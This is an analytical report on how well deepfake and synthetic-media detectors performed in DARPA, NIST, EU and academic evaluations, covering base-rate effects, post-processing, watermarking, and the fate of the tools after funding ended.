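A detector that scores above its overall AUC on one group of fakes must also score below it on the rest, provided every group is compared with the same genuine files. The overall AUC is then the average of the groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. For example, if laundered fakes made up a fifth of all fakes, an overall AUC of 0.81 and an AUC of 0.97 on laundered fakes would imply an AUC of (0.81 − 0.2 × 0.97) / 0.8, or 0.77, on the rest.

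### Comparing one year with another

The best image AUC fell slightly, from 0.83 in 2018 to 0.81 in 2020, despite continued funded research. This does not show that the detectors got worse, because harder tests could have hidden real progress. Between 2017 and 2020, NIST added new kinds of fakes, including computer-generated objects, rephotographed pictures and the output of generators.

The competitors also changed between tests. The best AUC for splice detection fell from 0.77 in 2018 to 0.60 in 2020, but four teams entered the first test and only Kitware entered the second. In video, the number of teams rose from four to nine. The best video AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.92, which is too large a jump to dismiss, but at a 5 percent false alarm rate, the best detection rate rose only from 12 to 27 percent.

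Lee and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing 2017 with 2018, and noted that both the data and the detectors were different. NIST could have separated the two effects by running old detectors on new tests, which became practical once teams delivered their detectors as containers. But the yearly results that Fiscus and Guan chart come from running each year's detectors on that year's data.

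The tests of AI-generated content were especially hard to interpret. NIST's 2018 challenge on generated images was, as far as Lee and colleagues knew, the first of its kind. The best of nine teams caught 59 percent of the fakes at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. But many of the fakes also contained ordinary edits, such as a color adjustment, so a detector could have flagged them without detecting the generated content. Lee and colleagues urged caution in interpreting the results.

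### OpenMFC

After MediFor ended, NIST continued the tests in a public version, OpenMFC, which it describes in *Open Media Forensics Challenge*. Anyone could enter for free, but NIST did not pay participants. Participants downloaded the test files, ran their own detectors, and uploaded the scores to a website that displayed a ranking. NIST kept the answers private. Each participant could enter up to ten systems per task and submit results for each system as often as they liked.

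For most tasks, NIST reused MediFor's test sets. The image and video editing tests came from 2019, and the deepfake tests came from the 2018 challenge on generated content. Mayachitra's June 2021 submission on the 2019 images had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 97 percent of the manipulated images at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The next team had an AUC of 0.62 and detected 7 percent.

The gap probably comes more from the test than from the detector. Mayachitra had taken part in MediFor, and the name of its best 2020 detector suggests that the team trained it on data from 2017, 2018 and 2019. That detector scored 0.814 on the new images of 2020. If Mayachitra had already trained on the 2019 images or close variants of them, a near-perfect score on them is weak evidence of how well the detector handles unfamiliar files. The rules allowed such training, since participants could use any data they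 could legally use.

OpenMFC also attracted few participants. The rankings show no entries for edited video or for a small splice test that NIST had added for beginners. Two teams entered deepfake video detection, which was tested on just over 100 videos from 2018. CERTH, the Greek center that had coordinated vera.ai, took first place in June 2024 with an AUC of 0.82 and a detection rate of 60 percent. NIST has since marked the evaluation as finished.

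### SemaFor's 111 tasks

DARPA's second program was broader, but outsiders can learn less from its published results. In *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, Cassani and Bautista report an evaluation of detection, attribution and characterization across 111 tasks covering text, images, audio and video. The evaluation revealed both strengths and weaknesses.

A companion paper, *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations* (Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues, 2025), reports that detectors did very well on AI-generated images, but that their detection rate fell to 47 percent when someone had pasted part of one picture into another. The same kind of edit had caused trouble in MediFor. Detectors did consistently well on synthetic audio, though less well after post-processing and with certain generators. For deepfake video, the average detection rate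 was 71 percent, and results were worse for newer generators.

Characterization worked for simple labels, such as the category of audience a message was aimed at, but not for subtler judgments about intent. Finding contradictions between media, such as between a picture and its text, was the hardest task. DARPA had based much of its case for SemaFor on such contradictions, so this result weakens the argument that forgers' mistakes of meaning would give defenders a lasting advantage. It does not refute that argument, because the programs may have missed contradictions.

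The evaluators also tested more than 300 people, who were right about two-thirds of the time on manipulated images and 48 percent of the time on AI-generated text, slightly below chance. Detection software did better on most tasks. In trials, military, police and media users wanted explanations even more than accuracy or speed. A single combined score confused them when the detectors behind it disagreed, and they preferred to see the separate results with reasons.

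DARPA does not appear to have published whether the teams met SemaFor's phase targets. The figures from Cassani and colleagues do not show whether they did, because they give detection rates without the matching false alarm rates. The average detection rate for deepfake video was 71 percent, and the first target was 80 percent at 10 percent false alarms. If the detectors had wrongly flagged only 2 percent of genuine videos, a lower threshold might have brought them up to the target. The evaluators also used balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine files correctly passed. With both numbers for a task, a reader could work out the false alarm rate. For example, a detection rate of 71 percent and a balanced accuracy of 80 percent would imply a false alarm rate of 11 percent.

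The source of these results matters too. Laura Cassani, lead author on both papers, led SemaFor's testing for the company Aptima and now oversees the transfer of its technology to users. The companion paper's authors all work for Aptima. They report clear failures, which counts in their favor, but they also chose which of the 111 results to describe in numbers.

### When fakes are rare

The rarer fakes are, the larger the share of a detector's alarms that are false. If D is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate and p is the share of files that are fake, then:

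Share of flagged files that are fake = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose one file in 1,000 is fake, and a detector meets SemaFor's final target of catching 90 percent of fakes while wrongly flagging 5 percent of genuine files. Among 100,000 files, 100 are fake and 99,900 are genuine. The detector flags 90 fakes and 4,995 genuine files, so about 1.8 percent of the 5,085 files it flags are fake.

The next table applies the formula to actual results from 2020, all at 5 percent false alarms.

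| Detector | Detection rate | Correct alarms if half the files are fake | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemaFor's final target | 90% | 95% | 1.8% |
| Best image detector with published rates | 44% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Best video detector without headers | 27% | 84% | 0.5% |
| Best video detector with headers | 94% | 95% | 1.8% |

Test sets contain a far higher share of fakes than most real collections do. About 19 percent of the files in the 2018 image test were fake, and at that rate roughly two-thirds of the best detector's alarms were correct. If only one file in 1,000 were fake, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

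If one file in 1,000 is fake, catching more fakes would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that caught every fake but also flagged 5 percent of genuine files would be right in only 2 percent of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct at a 90 percent detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent, or one genuine file in 1,100. Measuring such a low rate takes a great many genuine files. NIST's 2018 video test had 713, so a detector with that rate would most likely have produced one false alarm or none, and a detector several times worse might have done the same.

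A second detector can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the second detector had the same two rates and checked every file the first one flagged, about 24 percent of the files flagged by both would be fake, and the pair would catch 81 percent of all fakes. The improvement would be much smaller if both detectors reacted to compression.

How much these false alarms matter depends on who has to deal with them. An intelligence analyst with 100,000 files could review only the 5,000 or so that the detector flagged and still find 90 of the 100 fakes. If the analyst already had reason to suspect the files, and one in ten was fake, two-thirds of the alarms would be correct. A social network that checked 100 million uploads a day would wrongly flag about five million.

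## Whether detection kept pace with generation

Many detectors are almost perfect on the fakes their developers used to build them, but do no better than guessing on fakes that circulate a few years later. Whether detection has kept pace with generation therefore depends on the test. Researchers have tested detectors on fakes from generators the developers knew, fakes from new generators, post-processed files, and files collected from circulation.

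### Known generators

Researchers can still train a detector that catches nearly every fake if they have enough recent examples. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, describes a detector that reached an AUC above 0.998 on deepfakes made with techniques current at the time.

The results are worse with few training examples. For the *DF26* benchmark, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 genuine clips of one person speaking in public and imitated them with seven recent video generators. In a side experiment, they trained the same detector three times, each time on one generator's versions of the 71 clips that show official statements. Its AUC on other videos from that generator was between 0.78 and 0.83.

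### New generators

The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020 was an early test of how well detectors handle unfamiliar fakes. Facebook, now Meta, ran it with other companies and several universities, and offered $1 million in prizes. The 2,114 participants trained their detectors on about 115,000 videos and could see how they ranked on a public test. The organizers then ran the detectors on 10,000 hidden videos, which included material from the internet and new kinds of distortion. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best accuracy was 82.56 percent on the public test and 65.18 percent on the hidden one.

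These figures are probably not the share of videos that the detectors classified correctly. The organizers ranked detectors by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a detector gave to the right answer. The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, which matches the reported accuracy of 65.18 percent. If the accuracy was calculated this way, it is a kind of average probability. A detector that gave every right answer a probability of 0.6518 would get the same score and still classify every video correctly.

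The hidden test was still clearly harder. The top five detectors on it had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public test. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that only 60 percent of submissions did at least as well as giving every video a probability of 0.5.

Detectors also lose accuracy quickly. Richings and colleagues developed a method whose detection rate fell by more than 30 percent on deepfakes made with techniques from six months later.

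Detectors lose more accuracy when new fakes differ more from the ones they trained on. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. On a 2025 collection of newer face swaps and animated faces, their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. On DF26, where the generators made the whole scene, they ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. One detector had an AUC of 0.14 on videos from the commercial generator Grok Imagine, meaning it usually rated them less suspicious than genuine clips. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.86, but a user cannot know when to do that.

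Newer training data helped in some cases. Training the best detector on videos from HunyuanVideo, a generator that anyone can download, raised its AUC from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Google's Veo, although the training data included no videos from either. Training on Wan, another open generator, barely changed the detector's average AUC, and training on a third, LTX, lowered it.

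Two competitions called SAFE, sponsored by the American nonprofit UL Research Institutes, tested newer detectors in 2025. Participants submitted their detectors without seeing the test files. During the competitions they received scores on only part of the data, with the names of the generators removed. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, and *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues) describes the second.

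| | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | 21,000 files, 90 hours | 6,000 clips, 20 hours |
| Generators | 17 in the summary, 13 in the tables | 13 |
| Sources of genuine files | 21 | 21 |
| Participation | 12 teams, over 700 submissions | 12 teams, over 600 submissions |
| Best balanced accuracy, unprocessed files | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| After common post-processing | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| After deliberate laundering | 0.66 | No separate task |

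In the video challenge, the top five teams averaged an AUC of 0.94 on the six generators for which they had received feedback, and 0.84 on the seven others. Three of those seven were unusual, such as one that simulates driving, but the teams averaged only about 0.85 on the other four.

Training on many generators may reduce this gap. The team from Politecnico di Milano trained on more than 45 generators, and its AUC was 0.93 with feedback and 0.91 without. The winning team, from Naples, trained on four, and its AUC fell from 0.98 with feedback to 0.89 without. However, Milan's training data overlapped slightly with the test data, which could explain part of the difference.

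Feedback mattered a great deal in the audio challenge. The winner, also from Politecnico di Milano, had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 with its first submission and 0.87 with its last. No team scored above 0.65 with its first submission. Some first submissions may have been trial runs, but a newsroom facing a new generator is in much the same position as a team making its first submission, because nobody scores its guesses.

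In its GenAI program, NIST tested text generators submitted by some teams against detectors submitted by others. In the pilot, which began in April 2024, the generators summarized sets of articles and the detectors tried to distinguish these summaries from human ones. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) report in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* that some generators fooled most detectors, while some detectors recognized the output of almost every generator. Detectors improved over three rounds, but the number of outside detector teams fell from 11 to 8 and then to 6, so part of the improvement may have come from weaker teams dropping out. The pilot excluded text that people had written with the help of AI.

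### After post-processing

Unlike NIST in its MediFor tests, the organizers of the SAFE video challenge processed both fake and genuine files. They applied the same 14 operations to 78 generated and 84 genuine clips. The best AUC on these processed clips was 0.82, down from 0.93 on the unprocessed clips of the first task. The table gives the average for the five leading teams.

| Operation | AUC |
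|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Text overlay | 0.83 |
| Recompression, by three methods | 0.77–0.79 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.74 |
| Added noise | 0.72 |
| Filming the screen with a webcam | 0.62 |

Most of these changes are barely visible. According to Trapeznikov and colleagues, even on unprocessed clips, none of the detectors could operate at false alarm rates below 1 percent, which a platform where fakes are rare would need.

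In the audio challenge, the organizers processed only the generated speech. The Milan team detected 79 percent of unprocessed fakes, 67 percent after compression and similar changes, and 39 percent after laundering, which meant adding car noise or echo, or playing the speech aloud and recording it again. The team's false alarm rates were between 5 and 8 percent. The organizers chose the laundering methods that most reduced the detection rates of their own benchmark detectors, so the 39 percent figure is close to a worst case.

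Some processing made the fakes easier to detect. When the organizers re-encoded the fake speech with certain neural codecs, which use neural networks to compress sound, Milan's balanced accuracy rose to as much as 0.95. Trapeznikov and colleagues think this is because the codecs resemble parts of the speech generators. The genuine recordings had not gone through a codec, so a detector could also have scored higher by detecting the codec itself.

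Developers can prepare detectors for damaged files if the fakes are of a familiar kind. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026) ran a competition, *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, with pictures of swapped or animated faces that they had blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded. The winner had an AUC of 0.922 on the public test and 0.917 on a private test that added one forgery method and two kinds of damage. None of the pictures were fully generated.

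Older detectors do poorly on processed files from new generators. The *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), a competition, used images from 42 generators and 36 kinds of post-processing. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports a test of 12 published detectors on 10,000 images from that competition. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.62, and none caught more than 13.5 percent of fakes at a 5 percent false alarm rate.

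The results for video are similar. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a test on generated crisis videos before and after simulated sharing on social media. Seven detectors had an average AUC of 0.51 before sharing and 0.47 after. A newer detector based on a multimodal language model caught 50 percent of the original fakes, but only about 1 percent after the full simulation.

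### Files in circulation

TrueMedia, the nonprofit whose images AFP and Viginum later used, let journalists and then the public submit suspicious files for checking. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) labeled 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024. The files came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. The table compares nine free detectors' AUCs on these files with their AUCs on the test sets their developers had used. It also shows the best results after retraining and the best from commercial products.

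| Medium | Developers' test sets | Circulating files | Best after retraining | Best commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report average falls in AUC of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, although their detailed video figures imply a fall of about 41 percent. A detector that fell 50 percent from a perfect AUC of 1.0 would score 0.5, which is no better than chance.

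Outdated training data caused much of the fall. After retraining on 60 percent of the files, several audio and video detectors did about as well as commercial products on the remaining files. But the audio scores may be too high, because the labelers sometimes consulted commercial detectors when they could not trace a recording to its source. Background music, which forgers often add, made the retrained audio detectors miss many more fakes.

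In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues at Purdue University tested a wider range of detectors on 232 images and 173 videos about political subjects that had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025.

| Detectors | AUC, images | AUC, video |
|---|---|---|
| Three from SemaFor | 0.30–0.57 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Twelve from universities | 0.49–0.75 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Commercial products (nine for images, three for video) | 0.39–0.96 | 0.45–0.78 |
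| GPT-5, a general language model | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Four commercial products had AUCs of 0.94 or more on images, so a good detector could still separate most fakes from genuine pictures in 2025. None did nearly as well on video. The comparison is unfair to SemaFor's detectors, because their developers had trained them on a small range of generators, while the university detectors had newer and more varied training data.

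The set also contains few genuine files. A program that called everything fake correctly classified 86.21 percent of the images and 81.50 percent of the videos, which works out to only 32 genuine files of each kind. Small differences between the AUCs therefore mean little. GPT-5 may have had another advantage. Lin and colleagues note that paid language models can look up information online, and fact-checkers had already written about these files, so the model might have found the answer instead of working it out from the picture.

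The most widely used benchmarks give a more favorable impression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) argues that scores on them keep rising without a matching improvement on the deepfakes people encounter. Evidence from circulating files supports this for detectors that nobody updates, but those that companies keep retraining do much better on images and audio than on video.

### People and detectors on the same videos

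Shykula and colleagues also showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, over 232 sessions. The volunteers recognized 52.6 percent of the DF26 fakes and 76.0 percent of the genuine clips. In two collections of older kinds of deepfakes, they recognized 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes.

The volunteers did better than Shykula and colleagues suggest when they describe the 52.6 percent of fakes caught as close to chance. The volunteers called genuine clips fake 24 percent of the time, so someone guessing at that rate would have caught only 24 percent of the fakes. Their balanced accuracy was 64.3 percent. They did about as well as the best published detector, which had an equal error rate of 35.9 percent, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 64.1 percent.

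People and detectors had trouble with different generators, however.

| Generator | Fakes people recognized | AUCs of the nine detectors |
|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3, starting from a genuine frame | 25% | 0.61–0.84 |
| Wan 2.2, starting from a genuine frame | 34% | 0.61–0.88 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47% | 0.21–0.77 |
| Kling 3.0 | 58% | 0.27–0.72 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75% | 0.29–0.88 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 77% | 0.14–0.67 |

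People flagged the LTX videos about as often as genuine clips, but every detector did better than chance on them. With Grok Imagine, people spotted three-quarters of the fakes, while most detectors tended to rate genuine clips as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. A newsroom could therefore benefit from using both people and detectors.

Trained analysts with more time probably do better. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts can classify at least 90 percent of the TrueMedia files correctly, because a second labeler disagreed with less than 10 percent of the labels checked. But two analysts can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the labels are accurate. The analysts could also search for a file's source, and they excluded files they could not classify.

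### Making forgers work harder

Farid, quoted in Futurism, expected forgers to win in the end, but with more effort and risk. His prediction that they would win fits the evidence, since some fakes got past every detector in these tests.

No benchmark measures how much work a forger has to do, but evading detection appears to add little. Shykula and colleagues needed about 16 minutes of computing on one high-end chip for each video from the open generators. LTX, whose videos fooled people most often, took about three minutes. Filming a screen with a webcam reduced the average AUC of five strong detectors to 0.62. Detectors reach AUCs of up to 0.93 against a forger who takes no such precaution, so forensics still adds a step for careful forgers.

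Farid's point about risk is stronger for people who publish many fakes. If a detector catches only 30 percent of fakes, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of ten fakes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. But at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, someone who posts ten genuine files has a 40 percent chance of at least one alarm. An investigator would need several alarms, or other evidence, before accusing anyone.

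### Do generators still make semantic errors?

The semantic errors that DARPA cited to justify SemaFor have become less common but still occur. People probably recognized so many Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6 videos as AI-generated because something looked wrong, but they found almost nothing wrong with the LTX videos. A generator has few chances to make mistakes in a silent, five-second clip of one person talking, so longer videos with sound may contain more of them.

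DARPA's argument also doesn't account for forgers making many versions of a video and publishing the best. At three minutes a version, a forger can make ten in half an hour. If one version in four has no visible mistake, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of the ten will have none.

The best detectors of 2025 did not depend mainly on errors of meaning either. Several leading SAFE teams trained their detectors on genuine videos passed through part of a generator, which reproduces the content almost exactly but leaves traces of the processing. A detector can distinguish such a copy from its original only by those traces, so this training teaches it to ignore the content. Richings and colleagues found that their detector relied mostly on traces in single frames, not on inconsistencies over time.

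This is roughly the opposite of what DARPA expected in 2019, when it warned that statistical detectors were becoming insufficient. DARPA was right that these detectors are fragile, as the results after recompression and refilming confirm, but researchers have kept them useful by retraining them. Finding contradictions between media, however, remained SemaFor's hardest task. Trapeznikov and colleagues, whose group includes several people who worked on SemaFor, now write that generators increasingly defeat "traditional semantic inconsistency markers".

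One part of DARPA's idea, comparing a file with the real world, has held up better because a generator cannot change other records of an event. Fact-checkers rely on such records when they look for a picture's original, and GPT-5 may have done the same in the political test. But these checks need outside evidence, and there may be none for a fake phone call or a private video.

### Watermarks and signed provenance

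Some researchers and governments want to put more effort into marking files when they are made. A watermark is a signal that a generator hides in its output for a matching program to read. Signed provenance is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file with a digital signature that reveals tampering. Content Credentials, from the industry group C2PA, is the best-known version. After the 2020 challenge, Meta suggested that provenance and context might help detection more than image analysis alone. The EU's AI Act requires labels on certain AI-generated content, and a draft code of practice encourages watermarking, as Docter-Loeb reports.

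The main advantage of hidden marks is that they do not depend on mistakes by the generator. A program that checks for a specific mark should also rarely find it in a genuine photograph, so it could have a much lower false alarm rate than a detector that looks for such mistakes.

Watermarks work only if the generator's maker adds them and nobody removes them. Anyone can download the three open generators in DF26 and run them without a watermark. Suppose 70 percent of fakes come from generators that add a watermark, and 90 percent of those watermarks survive cropping and compression. A program that checks for watermarks would then find 63 percent of the fakes, and it could not distinguish the other 37 percent from genuine files without a watermark. Lin and colleagues warn that labels could make people trust misleading content that lacks one. A generator's watermark also would not reveal a false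 caption or a simple edit.

Signed provenance can also help a newsroom prove that its own photographs are genuine, which a detector cannot do reliably. But many genuine pictures will lack a signature for years, because people use old cameras and some websites remove the records.

Few public numbers are available for comparing watermarks with detectors. None of the benchmarks described here measured how often watermarks survive on circulating files. NIST scheduled a challenge on embedding and detecting image watermarks for October 2026, and its GenAI tests of image and audio detectors are still to come. For now, the case for marking rests on how the technology works and on the weaknesses of detectors rather than on a direct comparison.

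### What detection owes to the public programs

The two SAFE challenges suggest that public money produced some of the strongest detection groups and tools, though nobody can know how well detection would have done without the public programs. The winning teams came from Naples and Politecnico di Milano, which had both received American and European forensics money for years. The organizers also used two of SemaFor's audio detectors to set the difficulty of the first task, choosing the material so that both had a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Only the winner did better, and the runner-up reached 0.77.

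Other evidence suggests that much of the progress would have happened anyway. The best entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge adapted general image-recognition networks, and none used sensor noise or other traditional forensic techniques. The leading SAFE video teams also started from general-purpose vision networks built by other researchers. Commercial products did better than publicly funded detectors on circulating images, although the companies that made them may have drawn on published research or hired people whom the programs had trained. Test scores can't show how much, if at all, DARPA or EU funding contributed to those products in this way.

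## What happened to the tools when the funding ended

DARPA uses the word "transition" for handing a research result to someone who will use and maintain it. SemaFor ended in September 2024 and vera.ai a year later, and both left working tools that needed someone to take them over. The table gives the latest evidence on what happened to the main ones.

| Output | Latest sign of activity | Latest dated change to detectors | Known users |
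|---|---|---|---|
| SemaFor's open catalog | Available in March 2025 | No date given | None named by DARPA |
| SemaFor's integrated prototype | Lockheed Martin's contract, to October 2026 | No date given | None named by DARPA |
| Verification Plugin | Version 0.90, April 2026 | New deepfake video model, August 2025 | Over 160,000 a week, including journalists at AFP, Al Jazeera and dpa |
| Truly Media | On offer in early 2026 | New image detectors in a test version, by September 2025 | Reuters, DW, members of an EU fact-checking network |
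| OpenMFC | Last entries in June 2024, now closed | Not applicable | Six teams entered |

The date for each detector is when someone added the model to a tool. The model was trained earlier, and the maintainers' reports do not include the training date.

### SemaFor's catalog and public challenges

In March 2024, during SemaFor's last phase, DARPA opened a catalog of open-source tools from the program. *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (DARPA, 2024) described the output of the agency's two forensics programs as "hundreds of analytics and methods" and said DARPA would add tools to the catalog as they matured. SemaFor's website, *What is Semantic Forensics?*, leads to the catalog and is hosted by an organization outside government. A newsroom or police force can take a detector from such a catalog for free, but it has to install, test and retrain the software itself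 unless the original team still supports it.

DARPA started the AI FORCE challenges in the same month to draw in researchers from outside the program. It planned to publish tasks every four weeks, according to SemaFor's challenge page, whereas the program's own evaluations were eight months apart. In one challenge, participants had to distinguish fully generated images from genuine ones, including genuine images edited by ordinary means. In another, they had to name the model that made an image. Two more, SemaFor's *Avatar Attribution Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* and *Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Audio*, covered video and sound.

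SemaFor paid for AI FORCE, so the challenges needed a new sponsor when the program ended. About six months later, DARPA signed a cooperative research agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. DSRI was to run AI FORCE, announce the results and award research grants at academic conferences, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). A federal agency can contribute staff, equipment and know-how under such an agreement, but no money, so DSRI presumably pays for the grants itself.

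DSRI's director, Jill Crisman, also helped organize the two SAFE challenges of 2025. Her co-organizers came from Drexel University, Aptima and STR, which had supplied fakes to SemaFor under the name Systems & Technology Research. In the video challenge, Trapeznikov and colleagues ran every team's software on the same type of chip, with no internet connection, so that nobody could copy the test files or use an outside service. SemaFor's testing methods, and several of the people who did the testing, are therefore easier to trace after the funding ended than its detectors are.

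It is harder to tell whether any government agency adopted the detectors. DARPA (2019) had planned to hand them to intelligence agencies, the military and the police. In March 2025 it reported that it had been moving the technology to the US government since the program ended, but it named no agency, possibly because of secrecy. One prospective user, the State Department's Global Engagement Center, closed in December 2024.

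DARPA also kept paying for the integrated system. Lockheed Martin's August 2024 order, a month before SemaFor ended, made up just over half of the company's total for the program. That may mean no agency was yet ready to take over the prototype and pay for its upkeep.

### From evaluator to seller

In May 2025 DARPA's Commercial Strategy Office hired Aptima to find a market for SemaFor's technology. According to Biometric Update, the job includes identifying markets and developing prototypes for use outside military settings. Aptima (2025) announced that it would draw on its role as the program's "test and evaluation lead" to "explore commercial pathways", but named no product or customer. (PAR is the evaluator in DARPA's 2021 list of lead organizations, so Aptima may have worked under PAR or taken over later.)

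During SemaFor, DARPA barred the program's evaluator from working on detection or integration. An evaluator with a stake in a detector could favor it, for example by choosing test files it handles well or publishing only its better results. A company whose job is to find buyers for the detectors has a similar stake. The rule applied to SemaFor's contracts, so Aptima broke no rule by taking a later one, and nothing indicates that it owns the detectors. But most of the public evidence on how well the detectors work comes from tests that Aptima's staff ran and wrote up.

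There was a reasonable case for choosing Aptima, which knew how the detectors had performed on 111 tasks and what military, police and media users had asked for. A company that had built one of the detectors would have known less about the others and had more reason to promote its own.

The conflict is more serious if the company keeps testing detectors while it looks for buyers. Three Aptima employees co-wrote both SAFE papers, and the video challenge ended in autumn 2025, after Aptima had taken the contract. The results don't suggest favoritism, since university teams from Naples and Milan won, but a cautious buyer would still want tests from somebody else. Fully independent testers are scarce in a field this small. Purdue University researchers ran a separate test on political images and videos, but Purdue had itself led a SemaFor detection team.

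### The Verification Plugin

EU DisinfoLab promised that the browser plugin would "live on" after WeVerify, and the plugin has now outlasted the next grant too. Deutsche Welle's *WeVerify Recap* reported 57,000 weekly users in February 2022, between the two grants. Teyssou and colleagues reported 150,000 in September 2025, and Deutsche Welle's *Completing vera.ai* reported more than 160,000 in early 2026.

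The 2025 figure comes from Google's Chrome store, which probably counts browsers with the plugin installed, whether or not anyone opened it that week. Actual use of some parts is much lower. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Verification Assistant received 18,106 requests in all of 2025, or about 350 a week. That understates use of the whole plugin, because people can open its other tools directly. Requests to the Assistant grew during the year, but 31 percent failed when the software tried to read the web page. Some failed because users had entered wrong addresses, and others because websites block such programs or change their layout.

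The evidence on who uses the plugin is better than the evidence on who uses any of SemaFor's tools. The 72 people who rated it in mid-2025 were attending the fact-checkers' main annual conference and worked mainly for AFP, Al Jazeera, the German agency dpa, Lead Stories, Myth Detector, Deutsche Welle and France 24. Milner and colleagues report that about 61 percent used it often or very often. Two of those employers helped build the plugin, and people at such a conference are probably keener on verification tools than most journalists.

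AFP has kept the software up to date. It released version 0.87 a month before the grant ended, and the Chrome Web Store page *Fake news debunker InVID WeVerify VeraAI* lists version 0.90, from April 2026. The detectors may be less current. During vera.ai, AFP added image detectors on seven dates between October 2023 and June 2025, about one batch every three months, most of them for testers only. It is unclear whether the partners have kept up that pace without the grant. For the text detector, Milner and colleagues still refer to a paper from 2023. If the detector's training data date from then, they predate most of the language models people now use.

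The plugin offers registered users a cloned-voice detector from Hiya, an American company that acquired the Spanish startup Loccus. Fraunhofer's speech detector, which the EU helped fund, went only into Truly Media.

Nobody pays for the whole plugin between grants. AFP has committed to maintaining it and keeping it free. The University of Sheffield promised to support the Assistant in its present form for at least three years. Projects under the International Fact-Checking Network produced smaller additions, including a tool that shows how an edited picture differs from its original.

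Although the plugin's code is public, its more demanding analyses run on the partners' servers. If CERTH or Naples switched off a server, the plugin would lose the detector on it, and a volunteer with the public code could not bring it back. The plugin has already lost Firefox support because AFP lacked the staff time to maintain two versions of the code, though the developers have since begun to restore it.

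### Truly Media

Truly Media has steadier funding because newsrooms pay for it. Deutsche Welle owns it jointly with the Athens Technology Center (ATC), a software company. Teyssou and colleagues name Reuters' fact-checking team among its users, along with members of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network of fact-checkers and researchers.

A newsroom that uses Truly Media may not be using vera.ai's detectors. EBU's *And that's a wrap!* (2025) listed the image, audio and text detectors as available on the platform, but in the same month Teyssou and colleagues wrote that ATC and Deutsche Welle were still exploring whether to move the more mature ones into the production system. To do so, they would have to agree with each developer on license fees, hosting and a guaranteed level of service. A university group whose staff depend on the next grant can hardly guarantee service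 for years.

At vera.ai's final event, Tsabouraki (2025) reported in *vera.ai results integrated in Truly Media* that testers distrusted results without an explanation, even correct ones.

New EU projects cover some of the gap. ATC, Deutsche Welle and CERTH are partners in AI-CODE, which builds on vera.ai's results, and Deutsche Welle expected several more projects on disinformation to begin later in 2026. Ontotext planned to keep a public version of vera.ai's third main tool, the database of known fakes, but with only selected content and mainly to demonstrate its technology to potential customers.

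### The closure of OpenMFC

NIST held its last OpenMFC workshop in November 2023 and received the last entries in June 2024. It now marks the evaluation as finished on its website and gives no reason. The rankings contain 30 entries from six teams. In the test on deepfake images, the best AUC was 0.69. NIST added a test for hidden messages in 2022, but it drew only four entries, all from one team, and all scored close to chance.

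The age of the material probably discouraged people from using it. A team with a new detector had little to gain from showing that it could find deepfakes from 2018.

NIST has stopped scoring entries, so its test files are of little use as a test unless it releases the answers. The website still lists the scoring software, the Journaling Tool for recording edits, and the development sets, which come with answers.

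### Why detectors lose value quickly

Most research software keeps working as long as someone adapts it to new computers and websites. The plugin's tool for extracting still frames does much the same thing as it did in 2017, and the fact-checkers in the 2025 survey liked it best. When such a tool breaks, the user usually notices, because no frames appear.

A detector can become useless even if it still runs perfectly. It was trained to distinguish genuine files from the output of certain generators, and a new generator may leave different traces. The detector still produces scores, but the user sees no warning that they have become less reliable.

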